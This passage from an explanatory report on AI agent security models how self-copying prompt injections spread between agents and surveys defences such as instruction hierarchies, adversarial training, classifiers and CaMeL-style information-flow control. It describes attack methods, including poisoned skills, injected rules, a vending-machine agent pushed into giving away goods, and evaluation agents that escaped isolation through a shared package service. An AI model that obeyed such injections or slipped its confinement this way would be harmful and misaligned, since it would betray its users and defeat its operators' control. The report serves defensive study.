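AgentWorm combined self-copying messages with permanent changes to the agents' own files. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five models and counted a trial as a success if an agent wrote the injected text into its rules, carried out the payload after a restart, and later sent the text on to others while answering a routine message. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall. The rate was 82% when the compromised agent recommended a malicious skill, 55% when it sent the text directly, and 51% when it shared a link. The researchers had put the skill packages in place beforehand, so the 82% does not account for the chance that a marketplace or an owner would have rejected one.

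They write that the attack is "not a conventional jailbreak", because the agents reasoned that the message was a legitimate configuration update. However, the model Kimi-K2.5 often accepted the text and then refused to run the suspicious command in it. It sent the text on in 55% of trials but completed all three steps in only 40%, so in about 15% it spread the attack without running the command. A safeguard that blocks only the harmful action does not stop such an agent from spreading the attack.

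An attack can also weaken as agents copy it. Text that agents rewrote at every step became vaguer and less authoritative, and chains of direct messages averaged 3.0 steps out of a possible five. Chains that passed on a skill averaged 4.8, because the file never changed. *Thought Virus* tested something subtler than an instruction, using apparently unrelated words to bias one agent towards a concept. The bias spread through a network of six agents and similarly weakened, but did not disappear.

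### When an attack keeps spreading

Whether a self-copying text spreads or dies out depends on the average number of new agents that each compromised agent compromises. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, $R$. In the simplest case

$$R = kp,$$

where $k$ is the number of agents that a compromised agent reaches and $p$ is the chance that each of them both obeys the text and passes it on. The attack can keep growing only if $R$ is greater than one.

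Suppose each compromised agent reaches 20 others. If $p$ is 10%, then $R = 2.0$, and the expected number of new victims doubles with every round of copying. After ten rounds it is $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. If $p$ is 4%, then $R = 0.8$, and the expected total, including the first agent, is

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5.$$

So a modest improvement in the model's resistance, which lowers the chance of infection per contact from 10% to 4%, can be the difference between an epidemic and a few infections. Cutting the number of contacts from 20 to eight has the same effect on $R$, which depends only on the product of the two numbers.

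Growth is not certain even when $R$ is 2.0. The first agent has a 12% chance of compromising none of its 20 contacts ($0.9^{20}$), and the attack may also die out a round or two later. If every contact is independent, the chance that it keeps spreading is about 82%. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, calculated the threshold for growth using injection success rates measured on 2026 models. To pass it, an attack needs ten contacts per agent for Claude Opus 4.6, with a success rate of 10.7%, and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 29.6%. In a forum where every agent reads every post, $k$ is the number of agents minus one, so even a small forum can exceed both thresholds. These thresholds may be too low, because an agent that follows an injected instruction will not necessarily pass it on.

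$R$ also depends on the period over which contacts are counted. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines $k$ as the number of handoffs an agent makes before someone restores it. If the agent in the example makes its 20 contacts every day and its owner takes a week to notice, it reaches 140 others. At 4% each, $R$ is then 5.6 rather than 0.8. Zhang and colleagues estimate $R$ for AgentWorm at 2.0 on Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 on MiniMax-M2.5, counting five contacts over a single cycle and allowing the worm up to three attempts on each target. With one attempt, the worm succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 22% of the time, which gives an $R$ of 1.1 per cycle.

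How fast an attack spreads depends on how often agents load it, as well as on how much it grows each round. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes attacks that stay in stored files until an agent wakes on a schedule and loads them. With $R = 2.0$, ten rounds take ten hours if the agents wake hourly and ten days if they wake daily, so daily waking gives their owners far more time to react.

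An average can also hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced attacks that moved between agents through their memories. Among agents compromised early enough to spread the attack, 43% did not pass it on, while the 20% that spread it most caused 62% of the new cases. Most injected texts may therefore fail to spread, but one that reaches a well-connected agent can spread quickly. Finding and restricting those few agents would reduce $R$ more than restricting the same number chosen at random.

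### Many deployments, one model

The formula treats agents' responses as statistically independent, but thousands of assistants may run on the same model with nearly the same instructions. A text that works on one is then likely to work on the others, which is called correlated failure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives shared models as a reason not to assume independence.

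If a text has an independent 1% chance of succeeding against each of 10,000 identical assistants, sending it to all of them will compromise about 100. If instead one text in a hundred works on every assistant and the rest work on none, the average is still 100, but each text compromises either all 10,000 or none. An attacker who picks a text at random will then usually fail, but one who first finds a working text by testing on his own account can compromise every assistant.

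Correlated failure doesn't require agents to infect each other. If 10,000 people install a poisoned skill and it works on 4% of their agents, it compromises 400 agents without copying itself between them, regardless of $R$.

Using a variety of models should help. In Manjusha and Emani's tests, the same poisoned file succeeded five times as often on one model as on another, and if only half of an agent's contacts use the vulnerable model, $k$ is effectively halved. But models from different developers can share a weakness. In the AgentWorm tests, the skill route succeeded at least 53% of the time on all five models, and adapted attacks did about as well on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shared design, in which text from files enters the system prompt with full authority, and changing the model does not change that design.

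Sharing also helps defenders, because one fix can reach every user. OpenAI's update blocked the image route SpAIware used for every Mac user who installed it, while the owners of thousands of self-hosted agents would each have to clean up their own files.

### Laboratory worms and real ones

SpAIware worked on a product that people were using, but the published attack was a researcher's demonstration, and it stole data from one user's conversations without spreading to other users. Morris II did spread, in an email program that its creators wrote and ran on virtual machines on their laptops to avoid releasing a worm into existing applications. A later version used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, about one in five of the messages generated in one configuration compromised a new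 assistant. The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each compromised client compromised 20 more within one to three days. That is an $R$ of at least 20, but the email users were simulated, and their assistants all processed incoming mail automatically.

AgentWorm came closer to real conditions by using unmodified OpenClaw software, though on an isolated network. Its most alarming result is a projection, in which Zhang and colleagues applied the success rates from their trials to 40,000 agents, about the number of active OpenClaw installations. When they assumed that owners clean up 5% of compromised agents in each cycle, about 95% of the agents ended up compromised even with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. With half cleaned up in each cycle, the share was still 37% to 58%, depending on the model. They also assumed that every agent has five contacts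 and the same chance of infection, but nobody measured how many other agents a real OpenClaw installation communicates with. If most communicate only with their owners, $R$ could be below one.

Brodt and colleagues' survey includes two self-spreading attacks besides Morris II and Prompt Infection. AgentHopper spread through code repositories, and ZombieAgent copied itself through ChatGPT. These too were researchers' demonstrations. None of these studies documents a self-copying prompt spreading among the public's agents, but the researchers were testing what is possible and did not search for outbreaks, so the studies provide little evidence about whether one has occurred.

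*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2026 incident that agents caused through shared infrastructure. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider's text was involved, and the paper treats the incident as agents exploiting the systems meant to confine them, so it is not a case of prompt injection. But it shows that supposedly separate agents can have a channel between them that their operators didn't plan. An estimate of $k$ based on the system's design would then be too low.

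## The case for making the model itself resistant

Almost every attack described so far needed a model to follow instructions in text that it should only have read. An assistant that ignored the instructions in the SpAIware page or the Morris II email would not have leaked data or passed the attack on. Developers therefore train models to ignore instructions from third parties and to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers that check what the model reads and writes.

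### Why the model has to judge

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to sort out the arrangements for her trip on Friday. A taxi firm has emailed to ask for her home address and departure time. A parcel company she has never dealt with has emailed to ask for her home address and the days she will be away. Both senders are strangers asking for similar information, and answering either takes the same tool call. A rule that checks only where a text came from, or what the agent is about to send, would probably allow both replies or block both. Answering only the taxi firm requires understanding what the user is trying to do and why each sender might want the information. The model has her request and both emails in its context, along with general knowledge that a taxi firm needs a pickup address and time.

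*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as untrusted, but it accepts much of this. Agents may need to take in new instructions mid-task. Users state a task's limits in ordinary language, and those limits change during the task. The paper lists reliably translating these limits into formal rules as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, a rule outside the model will often be cruder than what the user meant.

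The argument has a gap, because understanding a message doesn't establish who sent it. If a burglar forges the taxi firm's message word for word, the model needs a fact from outside the text, such as a verified sender address, to detect the forgery. The model also has to read the attacker's text in order to judge it, which gives the attacker a chance to influence that judgement. The taxi example shows that an agent which acts on requests it finds needs good judgement somewhere, but not that the judgement will hold up when someone is trying to corrupt it.

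Making the model itself resistant also has two practical advantages. A laboratory trains a model once, and every product built on it inherits the resistance, including products from small companies that will never write a security policy. The drawback is that an attack that defeats the model could work against all of those products at once. A resistant model also keeps the agent flexible. A ban on writing to new addresses would stop the agent from contacting the burglar, but it would also stop it from booking the user a taxi with a new company.

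Hardening a model can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack. OpenAI calls robustness to such attacks a "hard, open problem", and *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it. An advocate of hardening can accept both statements and ask how far training can lower the attacks' success rate.

Developers cannot train a model against every possible attack, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{250}$ texts of 50 tokens. But Damianakis and Psounis argue that effective injections come from comparatively few strategies, such as faking a trusted source, supplying a reason to comply or inventing a role for the model. If training on some examples of a strategy protects against the others, the number of possible texts matters much less. They also found that common benchmarks leave parts of the attack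 space untested, and that attackers in a public competition favoured the kinds of attack those benchmarks undersample. A good benchmark score may therefore be weak evidence that a model resists the strategies attackers prefer.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything that a tool returns. They built two sorts of training example:

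- Where the instructions agreed, they took a request with several parts, such as a short poem in Spanish, and divided the parts between messages of different rank. They trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once.
- Where the instructions conflicted, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

To simplify, the original method treated every instruction in web pages and other tool results as a conflict. A model that learned this perfectly would ignore the taxi firm as well as the parcel company. So the method taught the model a rule about where instructions come from instead of putting the argument from meaning into practice. The model usually follows this rule, but not always.

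Later rankings have more levels. Damianakis and Psounis combine the documents of several developers into one list, which puts the safety rules of the laboratory that trained the model first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the app developer's instructions and the user's messages. Web pages, retrieved documents and messages from other agents have no authority.

Text that a user quotes in a message has no authority to instruct the model, even though it arrives in the user's turn. If a user pastes in a suspicious email and asks what it means, the marker around the message labels the email as the user's text, and the model can tell only from the meaning that the user isn't giving the orders in it. Developers are still adjusting how models handle this. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the changes from the previous model.

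In principle, one ranking of instructions covers both prompt injections, which override an instruction below the top rank, and jailbreaks, which attack the top rank itself. But the ranking only helps against a jailbreak if the model recognises that a reworded request breaks a safety rule, and the model needs separate training to do that.

### Marking the data

A ranking is useless if the attacker can forge the markers that show where a text came from. StruQ (Chen et al., 2024) addresses this with ordinary code that runs before the model reads anything. The code puts the trusted instruction in one field and the data to be processed in another, separated by reserved tokens. It deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot close the data field early and open a fake instruction field.

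The researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The data field is clean in some examples and contains a planted instruction in others. The correct answer always responds to the instruction in the trusted field.

This training raises the probability of the right answer but never shows the model the wrong one. SecAlign, from many of the same researchers, shows it both. Each training example has an input $x$ with an injection in the data field, a good response $y_w$ that does the user's task, and a bad response $y_l$ that obeys the injection. Training minimises

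$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the training, $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a change. The loss falls when the good response gains probability relative to the bad one, compared with the frozen copy.

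At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the good response twice as likely and the bad one a hundred times less likely. The bracket becomes $0.1 \times \log 200 \approx 0.53$, and the loss drops to about 0.46. Most of that improvement comes from making the bad response less likely, which StruQ's training never does directly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both responses become less likely, as long as the bad one's probability falls by a larger factor.

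Both methods defend against injection but not jailbreaks, because a user types a jailbreak directly into the trusted instruction field. They also depend on the program putting text in the correct field. If an agent loads a downloaded skill file as part of its instructions, as in the poisoned skills experiment, the attacker's text ends up in the trusted field. Both methods also teach the model to ignore every instruction in the data field, which suits a translation tool better than an agent that has to book taxis.

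ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes how the model represents text. A model turns each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Normally the word "delete" gets the same embedding in the user's order and in a stranger's email, and the model has to work out from the surrounding tokens whether the word is part of an instruction or data. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, such as those in the email, by 90 degrees. If the list is split into pairs, each pair $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. This adds no parameters and preserves the distances between data tokens, so the model can still learn to read them. The researchers then fine-tune the model to use both versions.

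The rotation marks every data token as data, so the model doesn't have to rely on a marker that may be thousands of tokens back. The program selects which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by choosing different words. But the later layers still process instruction and data tokens together, which is necessary for tasks like summarising an email. The rotation therefore makes the boundary easier to learn but doesn't enforce it. Like StruQ and SecAlign, it defends only against injection.

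### Training against an automated attacker

Fixed training examples go stale once attackers find something new, and human testers are too slow to supply replacements at the scale that training needs. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger version:

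1. OpenAI builds simulated settings, each with a statement of what the attacker controls and what counts as success. The attacker might control an email's body, a banner on a web page or part of a file.
2. The attacking model, GPT-Red, plants a text, observes what the defending model does and tries again.
3. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for a successful attack. It rewards the defenders for resisting and for completing their original task.
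4. Both sides train at once, so as the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.
5. Once GPT-Red is finished, OpenAI uses it to generate injections for training the model it will release.

In a simple formulation, the attacker's reward is $a$, which is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The defender's reward is $(1-a)u$, where $u$ is 1 if the defender completes the user's task and 0 otherwise. Without $u$, a defender could get the full reward by refusing to do anything. OpenAI also checked the released model for unnecessary refusals and lost abilities, and says it found neither.

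GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier injection contest and succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

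The models trained against GPT-Red became much better at resisting its attacks. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that use a fake chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). These attacks worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's injections. Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure measures resistance to an attacker whose output was in the training data, so other attackers may succeed more often. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in its use of injections in images, so models trained against it have presumably had less training on both.

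The method also works for jailbreaks, because only the definition of success has to change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on a fixed set of jailbreaks from automated attackers, without OpenAI's product filters. The refusal rate of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, ranged from 91.5% for cybersecurity to 98.3% for severe violence. In a high-risk biology category, Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%.

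That gap exaggerates the progress, because the attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier GPT models. The result is more persuasive because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also reports improvement against attackers that adapt over several turns, and it had kept those attackers out of training too.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

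A classifier gives a piece of text a score, and the program blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. Classifiers can scan each tool result for injections before the agent's model reads it, and they can scan the user's request, the model's answer or both for jailbreaks. A classifier trained to detect one kind of attack may miss the other.

Some classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, so they can detect a change in what the model is doing even if the words look harmless. Damianakis and Psounis list several such detectors for prompt injection. For jailbreaks, OpenAI says it added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, on top of trained refusals and other classifiers.

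The threshold forces a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, which gets worse when attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 100,000 contains an injection, and a classifier catches 99% of injections while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest emails. Out of 100,000 emails, it will probably catch the single attack, but it will also block about 100 honest messages. Developers face this trade-off in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company has chosen a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

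### What the developers measured

All the following figures are developers' own measurements of their products, although the security firm Gray Swan supplied the attacks for some of them.

A model's resistance to attack depends heavily on the setting. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts failed in a constrained coding environment with no extra safeguards. Against an agent that operated a graphical screen and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed long before the 200th, so some targets must be much harder to break than others.

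By May, the safeguards were making a much larger difference. Anthropic tested browser agents in 129 environments, and according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, with the model reasoning first in both cases. The rate without safeguards had been 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model itself was also improving. But most of the protection for Opus 4.8 came from the safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios with safeguards on.

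Gray Swan's benchmark allows a limited comparison between companies. It uses indirect injections collected from the company's public contests, and the usual score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results, and OpenAI published its own.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Anthropic's test | Success within 15 attempts, OpenAI's test |
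|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns with different results, so the two companies can't have run the same test. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks across coding, tool use and computer use, and Astra had safeguards enabled. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore aren't directly comparable. Each column still shows a clear improvement, and in OpenAI's test Astra's rate is less than a third of Sol's.

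On a single attempt, 0.2% of the attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 ran as a browser agent without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. The measured success rate against the same model can therefore differ by a factor of about 60, depending on the attacks, the setting and the safeguards. Even at 0.2% per attempt, 300 independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of at least one success.

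The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been 38% and 99%. The attacker's chances were still rising after ten attempts, so a score that stops at ten or 15 understates the risk from someone who can keep trying.

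OpenAI also reports that, in its internal tests with GPT-Red's attacks, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over individual attacks, and resistance to users who try to override higher-ranked instructions reached 99.99%. A failure rate of 0.21% would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks. The attacks from outside the company succeeded more often, but the tests differ in too many ways to say why.

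Another OpenAI test resembles the way instructions spread between agents. The researchers gave an agent an ordinary browsing task and left a simulated message board for it to find, with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol 11% of the time, and Astra never. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use. The test does suggest that training can make an agent less likely to obey another agent's message, which would lower the attack's reproduction number.

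Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. In tests as a coding and computer-use agent, without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

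Anthropic released the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. It also refused about 82.6% of malicious computer-use requests, more than Opus 5.5. In injection tests, most of which ran without production safeguards, it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. However, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly when it operated a graphical screen.

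Opus 5.5 is better at ignoring Gray Swan's planted instructions, but Haiku 5.5 is more likely to refuse a malicious request when it operates a computer, so a developer can't simply pick the more resistant model. Neither score measures how often both defences fail on the same text.

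## The case for enforcing the boundary outside the model

Training has made injections fail much more often, but it can't guarantee that an agent will never take certain actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes getting that guarantee from ordinary software. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program from an unknown source. The model may propose any action, and a program outside it checks each proposal against rules that the model cannot change.

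The paper gives two reasons not to let the model decide which actions are permitted. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so nobody can predict exactly what a model will take them to allow. And a model that behaves well on one input may propose a forbidden action on a slightly different one, which an attacker can search for. The paper also notes that attackers defeated one defence after another in image classifiers. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a defence that relies on the model to separate instructions from data. That may be too pessimistic, given how far attack success rates have fallen, but the case for outside enforcement needs only the weaker claim that nobody can rule such an attack out.

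Under this approach, the check gives the same result whatever led the model to propose a forbidden action, whether it obeyed a stranger's email or misunderstood its user. If the software blocks the action before it runs, the paper doesn't count it as a security violation.

The program that allows or rejects each action is called the reference monitor. The trusted computing base consists of this monitor, its rules, the operating system and anything else that must work correctly for the rules to be enforced. Engineers try to keep this base small so that they can check it thoroughly. A second language model would make a poor monitor, because an attacker might fool it too and nobody can state precisely what it will allow. According to the paper, robust models still help because they propose fewer bad actions for the monitor to catch.

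### Four principles from systems security

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. If the user asks the email assistant to summarise her new messages, the program can give the model tools to search and read mail but not to send it. An injected instruction to forward the mail then fails because the agent cannot carry it out.

Tamper resistance requires that the agent be unable to change the software and rules that confine it. Suppose the agent may write only to people in the user's contacts, but also has a tool for adding contacts. A stranger's email could instruct it to add him and then send him the mail. The monitor would approve both steps, because the attacker has used the agent to change the contact list that the rule relies on.

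Complete mediation requires the monitor to check every action, including indirect ones. In the OpenAI evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, restrictions covered the agents' direct network connections, but the agents could use a shared service for downloading software packages that could make unauthorised requests to the internet on their behalf. The paper argues that this boundary was incomplete, and that the incident doesn't show a complete one is impossible. It is responding to people who conclude from such incidents that capable models will escape any confinement. This is a fair defence of the principle, but an owner is protected only by the boundary actually built, and the paper accepts that a complete one is difficult to build.

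Secure information flow restricts what happens to data after the agent has read it. An assistant may need to read the user's medical letters and to email her colleagues, but it shouldn't email them the letters. Permissions for individual tools can't express that restriction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about sandboxes, which confine a program to certain resources. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The software therefore has to track where data came from and where it may go.

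The paper adds a principle about people, who misconfigure rules and approve requests they don't understand. A good design has to allow for both.

### Two models instead of one

When an agent reads a stranger's email before choosing its next action, the stranger can influence that choice. In April 2023, Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

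If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name. It then tells the controller to have VAR1 summarized, and the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, without having received the text of the email or the summary.

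Willison assumed that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment", so the controller must never pass that model's free text to the privileged model. The controller may pass on the model's choice from a fixed list of categories, after checking that the choice is on the list. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake can undo the protection by letting untrusted text reach the privileged model. The design also treats everything the user enters as trusted, including text that an attacker has persuaded the user to paste in.

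In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a further flaw in Willison's design. The design protects the control flow, which is the choice and order of the steps, but not the data flow, which is the values that pass from one step to the next. If the quarantined model looks up a colleague's email address in an attacker's text, it can return the attacker's address. The controller then carries out the right steps but sends the message to the wrong person. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and welcomed their solution, CaMeL, as the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

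### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

The planning model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. Simplified, the plan might be:

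```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("latest")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. The planning model finishes the plan before any tool opens the notes, so the notes cannot influence which steps it contains. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, then runs the lines in order.

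On the second line, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns a value. The plan can require this value to be formatted as an email address. The interpreter stores it as `address` and doesn't show it to the planning model.

The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Suppose everyone at the meeting can edit the notes, and the user has already shared the document with Bob. The labels would then look roughly like this:

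| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `name` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The file store, under a name taken from the notes | The user and Bob |

Extracting the address from the notes doesn't make it trustworthy. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the interpreter keeps the label attached to the value and checks the label when a tool call uses the value.

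Before it runs the last line, the interpreter calls the policy for sending email. The policy is a Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Suppose it allows an email if the recipient is already allowed to read everything in it. Bob has access to the document, so the interpreter sends the email. If the user had not shared the document with him, the interpreter would block the email or ask her to approve it.

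### The same request under attack

Now suppose an outside consultant who attended the meeting adds an injection and a jailbreak to the notes. Both work perfectly, so the reading model will write whatever the consultant wants. He wants the assistant to forward the user's mailbox to him and then delete the mailbox.

The reading model can't forward or delete the mailbox, because it has no tools. If it writes an order to delete the mailbox where the plan expects an email address, the value has the wrong form. Even where the plan accepts any text, the interpreter stores the order as data and doesn't execute it. The planning model never sees the order, so it can't obey it. The plan still has the same five lines, none of which forwards or deletes the mailbox.

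The consultant can still make the reading model return a false value. If the model gives the consultant's address as Bob's, the policy check finds that the consultant isn't permitted to read the document, and the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. If the model returns the name of a different document, the policy checks whether Bob may read that one. If Bob may, he receives the wrong document without any rule being broken, so false values remain a weakness of the design.

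In an ordinary agent, a jailbreak widens the range of actions that an injection can trigger. It can't add actions this way in CaMeL, because an injection can't add steps to the plan. Even if the reading model follows every planted instruction ($p = 1$) and never refuses ($q = 1$), $r$ is zero for any action outside the plan, so $pqr$ is zero too.

The reading model's safeguards still have some value. If the plan sends a colleague a summary of an email, a jailbroken reading model could turn the summary into a threat or a fraudulent request for money. The summary could also contain self-copying text like that in Morris II. But if the colleague's assistant had the same design, it would also treat the text as data, so the text might spread without being able to trigger actions.

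CaMeL doesn't protect against a malicious user. Its planning model writes the plan from the user's prompt, so a user can still jailbreak that model, as the operators of the Claude Code espionage campaign did with an ordinary agent.

### Labels that restrict the next action

Some requests can't be fully planned in advance. If a user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks from her to-do list, the planning model can't select all the tools it needs until the list has been read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose one action at a time. FIDES relies for protection on information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and enforces rules on where that data may go.

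Each label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent produces something from two pieces of data with labels $(i_1, R_1)$ and $(i_2, R_2)$, the result has the label

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2),$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is untrusted if either piece is untrusted. A result is therefore only as trustworthy as its worst source, and only people who could read both sources may read it.

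Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}.$$

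The agent can't send Marco a reply without approval, because the reply might contain the figures. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would be $\{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\}$, and the agent could send the reply without approval.

Two rules use these labels. The trusted-action rule lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Developers can apply the rule to selected arguments of the action as well, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message. The permitted-flow rule lets the agent send data only to people who have permission to read it.

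*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent send data out only if the order comes from a trusted source or the recipients are already allowed to read the data. A user can therefore tell the agent to send a confidential report to someone new. But once the agent has read a stranger's email, it can send the report only to people who are already allowed to read it.

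Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent with such rules. The agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and an attacker has added an instruction to one of them to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. If the model obeys, it can read the file, but the contents are labeled "private", and that label then applies to the agent's context too. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the program blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, even though the attack fooled the model.

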